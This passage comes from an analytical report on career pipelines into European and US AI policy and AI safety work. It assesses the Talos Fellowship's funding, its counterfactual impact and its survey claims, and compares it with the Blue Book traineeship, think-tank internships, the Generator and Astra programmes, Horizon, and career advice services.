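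It also limits where fellows can work. A ministry may have rules against accepting staff paid entirely by one foreign donor, or may not want to explain the arrangement to parliament. Some think tanks have the same concern. Talos therefore asked other donors for €200,000, which it would reserve for placements in European government institutions, enough for ten at €20,000 each.

The donor's views may matter as much as its nationality. Coefficient Giving has long been a major funder of effective altruism. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit have links to that movement. Bertuzzi also described a contest over the Office's priorities between people concerned with catastrophic risks and people who put human rights first. A government department that accepted a fellow paid by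 Coefficient Giving could be accused of taking sides in that contest, whatever the fellow's own views.

Talos had early evidence that the source of funding affected sensitive placements, but not that it was decisive for every role. It was also unsure whether government placements do more good than those at think tanks. MATS Research advises training people in real policy processes, which suggests that government placements might do more good, but its examples were American.

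In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute announced a $129,000 grant for the fellowship, enough for perhaps five junior placements (*Talos Network*, 2026). The grant does little to solve the problem with governments, because the Institute is also based in the United States and campaigns for strict enforcement of the AI Act. It has also hosted Talos fellows and employed former ones. A finance ministry looking for a neutral sponsor would probably prefer a European foundation with no position on AI regulation.

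### How many would have got there anyway

Talos reports that 58 of its 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025, or 70%, moved into work that contributes directly to AI policy and safety. This is a good record by the programme's own standards. Training for Good expected to move four to eight people into full-time AI governance jobs in Europe in 2023, and Talos's target for 2030 is 200 out of 400 people, or 50%.

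Some of the people behind the 70% are hard to classify. Francesco Tasin, a former summer fellow, studied AI and competition during the fellowship and later became a programme assistant working on European political economy, according to European Policy Centre's *Francesco Tasin*. That post may involve a lot of AI policy or very little. Mason-Williams was already doing a PhD in AI and continued it. The rate can't be compared with another programme's until someone outside Talos applies a fixed definition to all 83 people.

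The 83 also don't include all alumni, since Talos says its alumni network has more than 100 members. The others may have finished too recently to have found jobs. Including them would bring the rate below 58% if none of them has moved into the field.

The larger uncertainty is the counterfactual effect, meaning the difference Talos made compared with what would have happened without it. If a share c of the 58 would have found such work anyway, the number who owe their move to Talos is

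58 × (1 − c).

The table shows how this changes the result. Its last column is the 2026 budget divided by the number of additional people, assuming that Talos trains 50 fellows a year with the same success. This overstates the cost per additional person, because the budget also pays for the Policy Leaders Programme and the alumni network.

| Would have moved anyway | Moved because of Talos | Share of all 83 alumni | Cost per additional person |
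|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 70% | €72,000 |
| Half | 29 | 35% | €143,000 |
| Four-fifths | About 12 | 14% | €358,000 |

Many fellows may well have moved into AI policy without Talos. It accepts a small fraction of its applicants and prefers people with a deep interest in AI, and two of its fellows, Van Damme and Tzifa-Kratira, had already begun working on the subject when they were chosen. But paid junior posts are scarce, and Talos says many placements turn into permanent jobs for people who might not otherwise have entered the field.

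The best available comparison would be with people who reached the final interview and only just missed a place. Researchers could check what both groups were doing two years later, without knowing who had been a fellow. Some of those rejected would have joined another fellowship or the Commission, and those outcomes should count, because the successful applicants could have done the same without Talos. If 35% of the near-misses were working in AI policy or safety, half of Talos's success would have happened anyway, and if 56% were, four-fifths would have.

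Applicants who narrowly missed a place are still probably a little weaker than those who got one, so comparing the two groups would make Talos look better than it is. A lottery would avoid this. In each cohort, Talos could pick the ten strongest candidates as usual, then draw lots for the other ten places among 20 people it considered equally good.

Distinguishing a rate of 70% from one of 35% by the usual statistical standards takes about 31 people in each group, so four cohorts would be enough. At two cohorts a year, selection would take two years, followed by a wait for outcomes. But distinguishing 70% from 56% takes about 186 people in each group, or more than nine years of lotteries. A small study could therefore detect a large effect of Talos, but could not reliably distinguish a modest effect from none.

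Training for Good said it was conducting an external evaluation and expected to publish it in early 2024, but the evaluation does not seem to have appeared. The charity doubled the programme's size because early indications were good.

Talos may also have helped people who would have entered the field anyway to enter it sooner. If four-fifths of the 58 entered a year earlier because of Talos, the field gained about 46 years of work, in addition to the work of the 12 people who would never have entered without it. A donor who thinks the next few years of AI policy matter most would value that extra work highly.

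A reader of the late-2025 appeal raised a different doubt, asking whether Talos fellows do more to reduce the risk from AI than the people employers would otherwise have hired. Suppose a think tank has one vacancy and chooses a Talos fellow over another good candidate. The benefit is then only how much more the fellow reduces the risk than the other candidate would have, even if the fellow would otherwise have worked outside AI policy.

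This objection applies only partly to placements, because Talos's money pays for work that the host might not have funded. Its 17 think-tank placements in 2024 would amount to about six to eight years of work if each lasted four to six months. But the subsidy also makes it hard to learn much from the hosts' enthusiasm. Talos points out that many partners have taken fellows in every cohort since 2022, but a free analyst is easy to accept. It would be stronger evidence if hosts regularly hired fellows with their own money afterwards, and Talos could publish how often that happens without running a study.

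### Second place in a survey

Talos told donors that a 2025 survey of AI safety organisations had ranked it the "#2 source of AI policy talent globally", and described this as independent confirmation of its success. This was the 80,000 Hours survey of 38 leaders.

The published summary does put Talos second, but on a different list. Leaders were asked how job-seekers could best improve their skills, and the summary names the programmes that came up several times, in order: BlueDot's courses, Talos, MATS, and fellowships from GovAI, ERA and Pivotal. The list covers AI safety in general, including technical research, and a leader could recommend Talos to newcomers without having hired any of its fellows.

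The summary doesn't say how many leaders mentioned each programme, so second place could mean three mentions or 15. Talos may have seen unpublished answers that support its stronger claim. On the public evidence, Talos can fairly say that employers in the field know the fellowship and think well of it. That is a decent result for a three-year-old European programme competing with larger ones in Britain and the United States, but a good reputation doesn't establish how much difference the fellowship makes.

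The same leaders thought one to three years of general policy experience was plenty for an AI policy role. This experience could include reading legislation, contributing to public consultations and building relationships. A Talos placement would provide up to six months of it, and the rest could come from policy jobs unrelated to AI. The ordinary routes into European policy can therefore also prepare people for AI policy.

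### The Commission's own traineeship

The largest of these is the Blue Book traineeship, five months of paid work at the European Commission or another EU body. It offers around 1,000 places twice a year and pays about €1,538 a month, according to the European Commission (2026). That comes to roughly €7,700 over five months, compared with the €20,000 that Talos needs for a six-month placement. The comparison is rough because the Commission's figure leaves out the cost of running the scheme, and Talos's may include taxes and other employment costs.

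The Blue Book traineeship is open to all EU citizens, with a few places for others, and has no age limit. Applicants need a three-year degree and a good command of two official EU languages, one of which must be English, French or German. From March 2027 the scheme will also take graduates of vocational training. People who have already worked in the EU institutions for more than six weeks can't apply (EU4Georgia, *EU’s Blue Book traineeship programme opens to graduates from vocational education*, 2026), so someone who wants both a traineeship and a contract at the AI Office has to do the traineeship first.

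The odds of getting a Blue Book traineeship at the European Commission are better than at Talos, but still poor. The European Commission's *Commission updates its flagship Blue Book traineeship, by opening to graduates* (2026) reports about 36,000 applications a year for nearly 2,000 places, a success rate of between 5% and 6%. Trindade Pereira (2025), in *How has the Blue Book Traineeship programme evolved in the past five*, used data that Euronews obtained from the Commission and found a little over 19,000 applications in 2021, the busiest year since 2020. That lower figure would mean about one applicant in ten succeeds. The Commission may be counting applications that Euronews's data exclude, or interest may have grown quickly.

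A trainee sees how officials draft a proposal and get other departments to agree to it, experience that Talos has found hard to offer. But the places are spread over the whole Commission, 14 agencies and the EU's diplomatic service. Most trainees will work on subjects such as farming, fisheries, trade or translation, so someone who hopes to join the AI Office may well spend the five months on work unrelated to AI.

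The Commission doesn't report how many trainees later work on AI policy. The nearest evidence is an evaluation of a small scheme that gave promising junior staff two-year contracts at the lowest administrator grade. They spent six months in each of two unfamiliar departments and then a year in the department that had chosen them, much as a traditional British generalist might have started. They could also enter an internal competition for permanent posts.

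Between 2018 and 2020, the scheme received 1,724 eligible applications from Blue Book trainees and accepted 99 of them, or about 6%, according to the European Commission's *Evaluation Report Pilot programme Junior Professionals 2018-2020* (2020). It accepted 27 of the 148 contract agents who applied, about 18%. The department that now contains the AI Office had eight people selected from 64 eligible applications, nearly twice the average rate.

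These numbers aren't comparable with Talos's 70% because they cover only one way of staying at the Commission. A former trainee might instead take a contract post, join a think tank or go home to work for a ministry, and Talos would count any of those if the work involved AI. The numbers also date from before the AI Office existed. They do show that a traineeship rarely led straight to this kind of contract, and that people who already had a contract job were about three times as likely to get one.

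### Think tanks, parliaments and standards

Think tanks also recruit juniors directly, usually for less money. In September 2026 CEPS (2026), the Centre for European Policy Studies, advertised an internship in AI policy that paid recent graduates €1,200 a month, while enrolled students could claim up to €850 a month for rent and local transport. Fabian Kuzmic, a Talos fellow, works as a research assistant in the same unit as the internship, according to CEPS's *Fabian Kuzmic*, so both routes can lead there. However, interns need savings or help from their parents to live in Brussels on that allowance.

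| Route | Who can apply | Money | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talos Fellowship | Graduates, preferably EU citizens | About €20,000 per six-month placement | 58 of 83 alumni in relevant work, by Talos's count |
| Policy Leaders Programme | People with at least 8 years' experience, or 12 for training only | €5,000 a month on placement | None yet |
| Blue Book traineeship | Graduates with two EU languages; vocational graduates from 2027 | About €1,538 a month | 99 trainees accepted for two-year contracts, 2018–2020 |
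| CEPS internship | Students and recent graduates | €1,200 a month, or up to €850 in expenses for students | None published |

*Resources & opportunities for careers in European AI Policy* (2023) lists other routes into AI policy, including traineeships in national governments and jobs as assistants to members of the European Parliament. In a single day, an assistant may have to summarise a technical amendment, find out what other parties think of it and arrange a meeting about it, which is good practice for a generalist. The list recommends looking for assistant jobs after a European election, when new members choose their staff. The next election is in 2029, so a graduate who missed the 2024 round would have to wait for a vacancy.

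The list also encourages readers to consider a master's degree in the United States, on the grounds that many people could achieve more in American AI policy than in European. That advice is from October 2023, before the EU agreed on the AI Act, and is now much less persuasive for people whose citizenship allows them to join the AI Office.

Specialists can enter AI policy by helping to write technical standards, which turn a legal duty such as "manage the risk" into steps a company can follow. An engineer could do this without giving up engineering. StandICT.eu, an EU-funded programme, pays European experts to help write standards. It gave 35 fellowships in the first of nine planned rounds, in fields from AI and cybersecurity to smart cities, according to its *Following the Fellows Impact Report, Open Call 1*.

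Operators have far fewer options. Neither the Talos course nor the StandICT.eu grants are designed for someone who wants to run a programme or a charity, and Blue Book trainees learn how administration works in only one large institution. The closest option for them in Europe is probably GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* in Britain, which gave people from operations, events, fundraising and similar work three months to carry out their own project.

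## Residencies, courses and career services for generalists

People who want to run programmes or organisations will find more training in California and London than in Brussels, though some of it is online. Courses teach them about AI safety, residencies give them a project to run, and advisers introduce them to employers. Few programmes offer all three, so a newcomer may need several.

### Courses and bootcamps

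BlueDot's courses are a common first step. The organiser of an AI safety group in Spain wrote, in reply to the announcement of the 2026 residency by Kairos and Constellation, that they had known AI was a concern but not what to do about it until they took a BlueDot course. They then took BlueDot's bootcamp on AI safety operations because they couldn't find the same information anywhere else. The bootcamp helped, but it also showed them how much they still had to learn.

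Employers disagree about how much such a course is worth. Some leaders surveyed by 80,000 Hours would hire a talented person who had taken one, but Kairos and Constellation were thinking of roles that need more context than a BlueDot course provides. An employer also can't tell from a completed course whether someone can run a conference.

The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement's groups and conferences, runs a career bootcamp that attracts experienced people. One participant, who was also taking a BlueDot course, had classmates with 20 to 30 years' experience. The participant thought moving into AI governance at an ordinary company would be much easier and would probably pay more, but expected to do more good in AI safety. A bootcamp can keep such people interested for a few months, but after that they need job offers.

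According to *Concrete Generalist Projects in AI Safety and How to Do Them*, written by people who helped to prepare the residency, the field loses more potential generalists after they have learned about it than at any other stage. They understand AI safety but have no work to show a selective fellowship. If that is right, more introductory courses would mainly increase the number of people stuck at that stage.

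### Eleven weeks in Berkeley

The Generator Residency was meant to give such people work they could show. It ran from 15 June to 28 August 2026 at Constellation's offices in Berkeley, California, where many AI safety organisations work. Kairos and Constellation had planned for 15 to 30 people and took 27. The residency offered $6,000 a month, paid housing and travel, a project budget, and mentors from organisations such as METR, which tests what advanced AI models can do.

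Residents would spend the first few weeks meeting people in the field and refining their own project proposals, then carry the projects out alone or in groups. The organisers suggested projects such as a conference on a neglected subject, travel grants for promising students, or hiring systems for two or three small organisations. Selected residents could continue for another three months.

Around two-thirds of the residents described in *What 27 AI Safety Generalists Are Building This Summer* worked mainly on recruiting, training or connecting other people. Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton organised a three-day workshop for experienced professionals considering a move into AI safety. Joe Hajj interviewed more than ten managers in the field, found that they had typically started the role without training, and began piloting management workshops. Chanden Climaco invited 40 of the world's best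 competitive debaters to a weekend of talks, hoping to recruit some of them.

Two residents worked as chiefs of staff. Matt Handzel spent much of the summer recruiting for a new organisation, which meant writing job descriptions, setting up the hiring system and approaching candidates. Eliana Du assisted a senior manager at Constellation with tasks ranging from email to the search for a chief executive.

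The organisers used "generalist" broadly enough to include Matthew Kenney, whose project almost any other organiser would class as research. He tested whether AI models can report the decision rules they learned in training, and found that their reports contain real information but depend on how the question is worded.

A few projects dealt with policy. Manon Kempermann and Damin Curtis designed an eight-day programme in Washington for 15 technical AI safety professionals considering a move into policy. Harry Waterman ran a simulation of how parts of the US government might respond to a very rapid increase in AI capabilities. Talos would be a better choice for anyone who wants to learn how Brussels works.

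Many residents spent the summer helping other people enter or improve the field, so the value of their work depends on what those people do next. For example, the weekend will have been worth a lot if three of the 40 debaters go on to brief legislators, but not if they only come away with an interesting story.

The residency also drew on people already close to the field. In a discussion of Kairos and Constellation's *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*, someone who appears to be one of the residency's organisers said that outreach had focused "very intensely" on people who run effective altruism and AI safety groups. This focus makes sense if newcomers take months to learn the context, but some of those people would probably have found jobs in the field anyway.

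One reader pointed out that people with decades of experience often can't move to California for a summer because they have families, jobs and mortgages. Gen Stream, a pilot in London, is closer for Europeans and accepts people at an earlier stage. Its founders, themselves early-career generalists, look for competence and judgement more than credentials. They also warn that a cohort may not run if too few suitable people apply, so it would be unwise to resign from a job after only applying.

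### Whether a project convinces an employer

A few years ago, people could show they were good generalists by starting a project without asking anybody. Kairos and Constellation think this has become harder, because the field now has more organisations to coordinate with, and people without connections or a reputation are reluctant to try anything ambitious. A residency gives them a budget, advice and a reason to approach people.

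A project can reveal things that a work test can't. An applicant may write an excellent plan for a workshop in a test lasting a few hours, but a two-month project could show an employer whether the applicant noticed that the venue was too small, what they did when a speaker withdrew, and whether the workshop took place on time.

Projects are harder to compare than tests, though. Two residents who ran a workshop together may not have contributed equally, and their mentor may have made the best decisions. An outside employer has to ask someone who was there, so the project's value as evidence depends partly on whether the employer knows and trusts the mentor. Personal connections then matter again, although the residency was supposed to make them less important.

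The residency was also too short for many projects to show results. Lifland and Brinton's workshop was due to start on 11 September, two weeks after the programme ended. An employer who interviewed them in August could have asked about their planning, but not about how many participants had changed careers. The three-month extension would help the residents who got one.

There is some early evidence that organisations value residents' work. Bryan Sukidi built Talent Commons, a shared directory of candidates, and Kairos has since made it the first big task of a new team. Andrew Wei worked on recruiting and strategy at METR. But an organisation can be happy to use someone's work for a summer without wanting to employ them, and Marais's unpaid websites had not led to a paid contract after six months.

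Residents should at least find vacancies nearby. Kairos (2026) had grown to 12 people and was hiring for ten more posts, four of them with "generalist" in the title. It announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of further growth. The generalist posts pay $105,000 to $145,000, or up to $200,000 in the San Francisco area, far more than the €55,000 to €75,000 that Training for Good offered in 2023 for running Talos. If Kairos can't fill them, low pay will be a less likely explanation than it was in 2018.

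If Kairos hires its own residents, those will be real jobs, but they won't settle the question about evidence, because Kairos watched these people work all summer. An offer from an organisation that knew nothing about a resident except the project and a reference would be a better sign.

### Astra and its few places for field-builders

The Astra Fellowship, also run by Constellation, places fellows with a mentor who often works for an organisation that might hire them. Fellows get $8,400 a month for five months. Under the timetable for the January 2026 round (Opportunities for Youth, 2025), they spent two weeks defining their projects, then worked with their mentors and got career coaching until week 12. Those who stayed on after that could publish their results, look for a job or start an organisation.

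Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* reports that Michael Chen worked with METR during the fellowship and joined its policy team straight afterwards. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean began a scenario about the future of AI with their mentor, Daniel Kokotajlo, then co-founded the AI Futures Project. Their future colleagues had already seen their work, so all three had less need of a recognised credential. Their careers also show that a research fellowship can lead to policy work and new organisations, although Kairos and Constellation believe that research fellows rarely take jobs outside research.

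Field-building is a small part of Astra. Constellation's *Programs* lists it among the subjects fellows can work on, but the two main streams are technical research and "strategy and governance". Zurek, who had organised an effective altruism community, got one of the few field-building places. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek could not imagine an outsider becoming a field-builder without a similar opportunity. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that a paid period among the field's organisations can make a big difference to someone who already knows how to run a group.

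Constellation opened the strategy and governance stream in 2026 because organisations in its building wanted people who could think strategically and act without being told what to do. It heard that even graduates of established AI safety programmes often lacked these abilities at the level a full-time job requires. Constellation had a reason to emphasise this gap, because it had a new programme to fill. Still, if employers are disappointed by graduates of well-known programmes, having a fellowship on a CV can't be enough to get someone hired.

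The new stream is hard to enter from outside. Constellation expected to choose people with several years in AI safety, juniors who had shown strategic ability in earlier fellowships, and mid-career professionals with some exposure to the subject, perhaps through another fellowship. Applicants also needed two references, and Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream* encouraged them to include one from Constellation's own network where possible. A former civil servant who has just become interested in AI would probably need to complete another programme first, and meet people there who could act as references, to have a good chance of getting in.

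### Student groups

Running a university AI safety group is a lower-stakes way to learn generalist work. Organisers may plan events, recruit members and decide on strategy in the same week, and they quickly see whether people attend. Kairos supports them through the Pathfinder Fellowship, which replaced an Open Philanthropy scheme and an earlier Kairos one.

Groups start with $500, and fellows then draft a longer-term budget with the help of an experienced organiser. Kairos explained when it launched the programme that groups that aren't legal entities receive a payment card with a spending limit, so students don't have to put the money through their own bank accounts. This gives students some practice at operations and, unlike a payroll job at a charity, limits the damage they can do.

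Pathfinder accepts students from anywhere in the world. It publishes comments from group organisers at Durham, Oxford and Turin, and from one in Brazil who thought their group might not exist without the programme, or would have had about a fifth of the impact. People who run a programme naturally choose favourable comments, and none of these students could know how their group would have developed without help.

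Pathfinder grew from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100. Most still want to become researchers, according to Kairos and Constellation. The two organisations estimate five to ten hires a year from all such programmes. If one in ten of Pathfinder's current organisers chose field-building, they would match the top of that range.

Students who do choose it still lack an obvious next job. Vy Tran, a Generator resident, has been exploring a scheme to place experienced organisers full-time with promising university groups that have too few people to run them. Such a placement would be a useful step between running a student society and managing a national programme, provided the students still felt the group was theirs.

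### A funded job in Washington

The Horizon Fellowship goes furthest in giving people work in policy. It places experts on AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in US government agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for up to two years. The call for its 2027 cohort encouraged current students and recent graduates to apply, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal* (2026), so a long career is not always required.

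Fellows first take ten weeks of part-time online policy training, then work full-time for a salary of $78,000 to more than $190,000, depending on experience. Horizon has placed them in the White House, the Department of Commerce, Senate committees and the offices of members of the House of Representatives.

Horizon mostly starts with people who know a technology and teaches them to use that knowledge in government. Like Talos, it therefore trains translators and has little to offer someone who wants to manage a charity. But a Talos placement lasts four to six months, while a Horizon fellow may stay long enough to work on a bill through several drafts. An office can also give a fellow more responsibility if it knows they will be there next year.

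Because of their outside funding, people could suspect Horizon's fellows, like Talos's, of promoting their donors' views on AI. The stakes are higher if a fellow on a Senate committee helps write a law. Publishing the donors' names would let people judge for themselves. Keeping fellows away from subjects that matter to the donors would be safer, but might leave an AI expert with little to do.

### Advisers and a shared list of candidates

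Mid-career people can also get help without joining a programme. Successif, High Impact Professionals, Consultants for Impact and Probably Good give career advice and organise events, which suits people who can't leave a job for three months. An adviser who knows both sides can explain an unfamiliar CV to an employer.

Zurek values these services but thinks the field has nothing for experienced people on the scale of student groups. Such a scheme would have to reach many of them, give them a chance to gain experience in AI safety, and then connect them with employers. Advisers can reach a limited number of people and connect them with employers, but they can't provide the experience unless an organisation agrees to take someone on.

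Horizon's results give a rough idea of what lighter help can achieve. *Program Director, Talent*, a Horizon job advert, credits the organisation's events, advice and headhunting with "many dozens" of job changes among more than 1,000 people. If that means 50 to 100, at most about one person in ten changed jobs. That would be a poor result for a fellowship, but may be a good one for a service that gives some people only a few hours of attention.

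Employers could also share what they know about candidates. Programmes learn a lot about thousands of applicants each year and then reject most of them, including some who met the standard. Zurek suggested a common database of promising people who had narrowly missed a place, and Sukidi's Talent Commons is similar. Organisations contribute information about applicants and participants who consent, and others can search it when they have a vacancy. MATS, Kairos and Constellation have been working on an early pilot.

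The database could help someone who impressed a stranger in one hiring round but has no friends in the field. It could also make mistakes last longer, since five other employers may see a low mark from one tired assessor and decide not to interview the applicant. Candidates can reduce this risk by viewing everything on their profiles, adding to it or leaving the database, though they may worry that leaving looks suspicious. The database also leaves out people who have never applied to anything, so it won't replace searching for experienced managers in other movements.

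### What the organisers count as success

Several organisers publish some results, but they count different things.

| Programme | Reported result | Who was counted |
|---|---|---|
| Astra | Over 80% now work full-time in AI safety | The first cohort |
| All Kairos programmes | About 80 people in full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations | Past participants whom Kairos could trace |
| Horizon Fellowship | 100% placed, and a "large majority" of alumni still in policy or public service | More than 80 fellows since 2022, with 35 more in 2026 |
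| Generator | Descriptions of projects, with no placement figure yet | 27 residents |

Astra's figure covers the whole fellowship, so readers can't use it to judge the field-building places. Some fellows may also have been heading into AI safety already.

Kairos counts 80 past participants who now work in the field, a figure it considers conservative. It used an AI agent to search for them, and staff checked each result. Kairos believes it was largely responsible for many of these careers. One round of its SPAR research programme now takes more than 500 people, so the 80 are probably a small share of everyone who has taken part. Many of the others are students who may not want a job yet.

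Kairos also thinks that its most promising participants, roughly the top tenth of SPAR participants and the top third of Pathfinder fellows, now begin useful work within five to nine months. Its earlier estimate was one to three years. Staff chose these groups themselves, and may partly judge how promising someone is by how fast they progress.

The 100% placement rate in Horizon's *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship* shows that government offices and think tanks want the fellows. But the placement is a funded part of the programme, so it is comparable to a Talos placement, not to the job that a Talos fellow finds afterwards. The share of fellows who stay in policy is more useful, but it is described only as a "large majority", which could mean 65% or 95%.

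Surveys of alumni have a different weakness, which is that successful alumni may be more likely to reply. *Where do MATS alumni go?* draws on 123 voluntary responses to a 2025 survey and warns that they came mostly from engaged and successful alumni. Suppose 60 of 100 former fellows reply and 48 of them, or 80%, work in the field. If only half of the other 40 work in it, the true figure is 68%. Even a complete survey would go out of date, because people leave the field. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which accompanies a dataset of more than 600 alumni of research fellowships, leaves it to others to find out how many still work in AI safety after one, two or three years.

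Kairos calls Generator's first cohort successful and plans to continue the program. It has been looking for someone to run each round from recruitment to placement, according to the *Opportunities Board* for effective altruism jobs. The original aim was to place most job-seeking residents in full-time roles within 12 months, which means by the end of August 2027.

Whether the programme meets its target depends heavily on who counts as job-seeking. If ten of the 27 participants return to university or continue their own projects, nine jobs among the other 17 would meet the target, although only a third of the cohort would have been hired. By the organisers' estimate, nine jobs would still roughly double the number of field-builders hired through such programmes each year. Because the cohort is small, Kairos could publish what all 27 are doing, who employs them and whether that employer had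 worked with them before.
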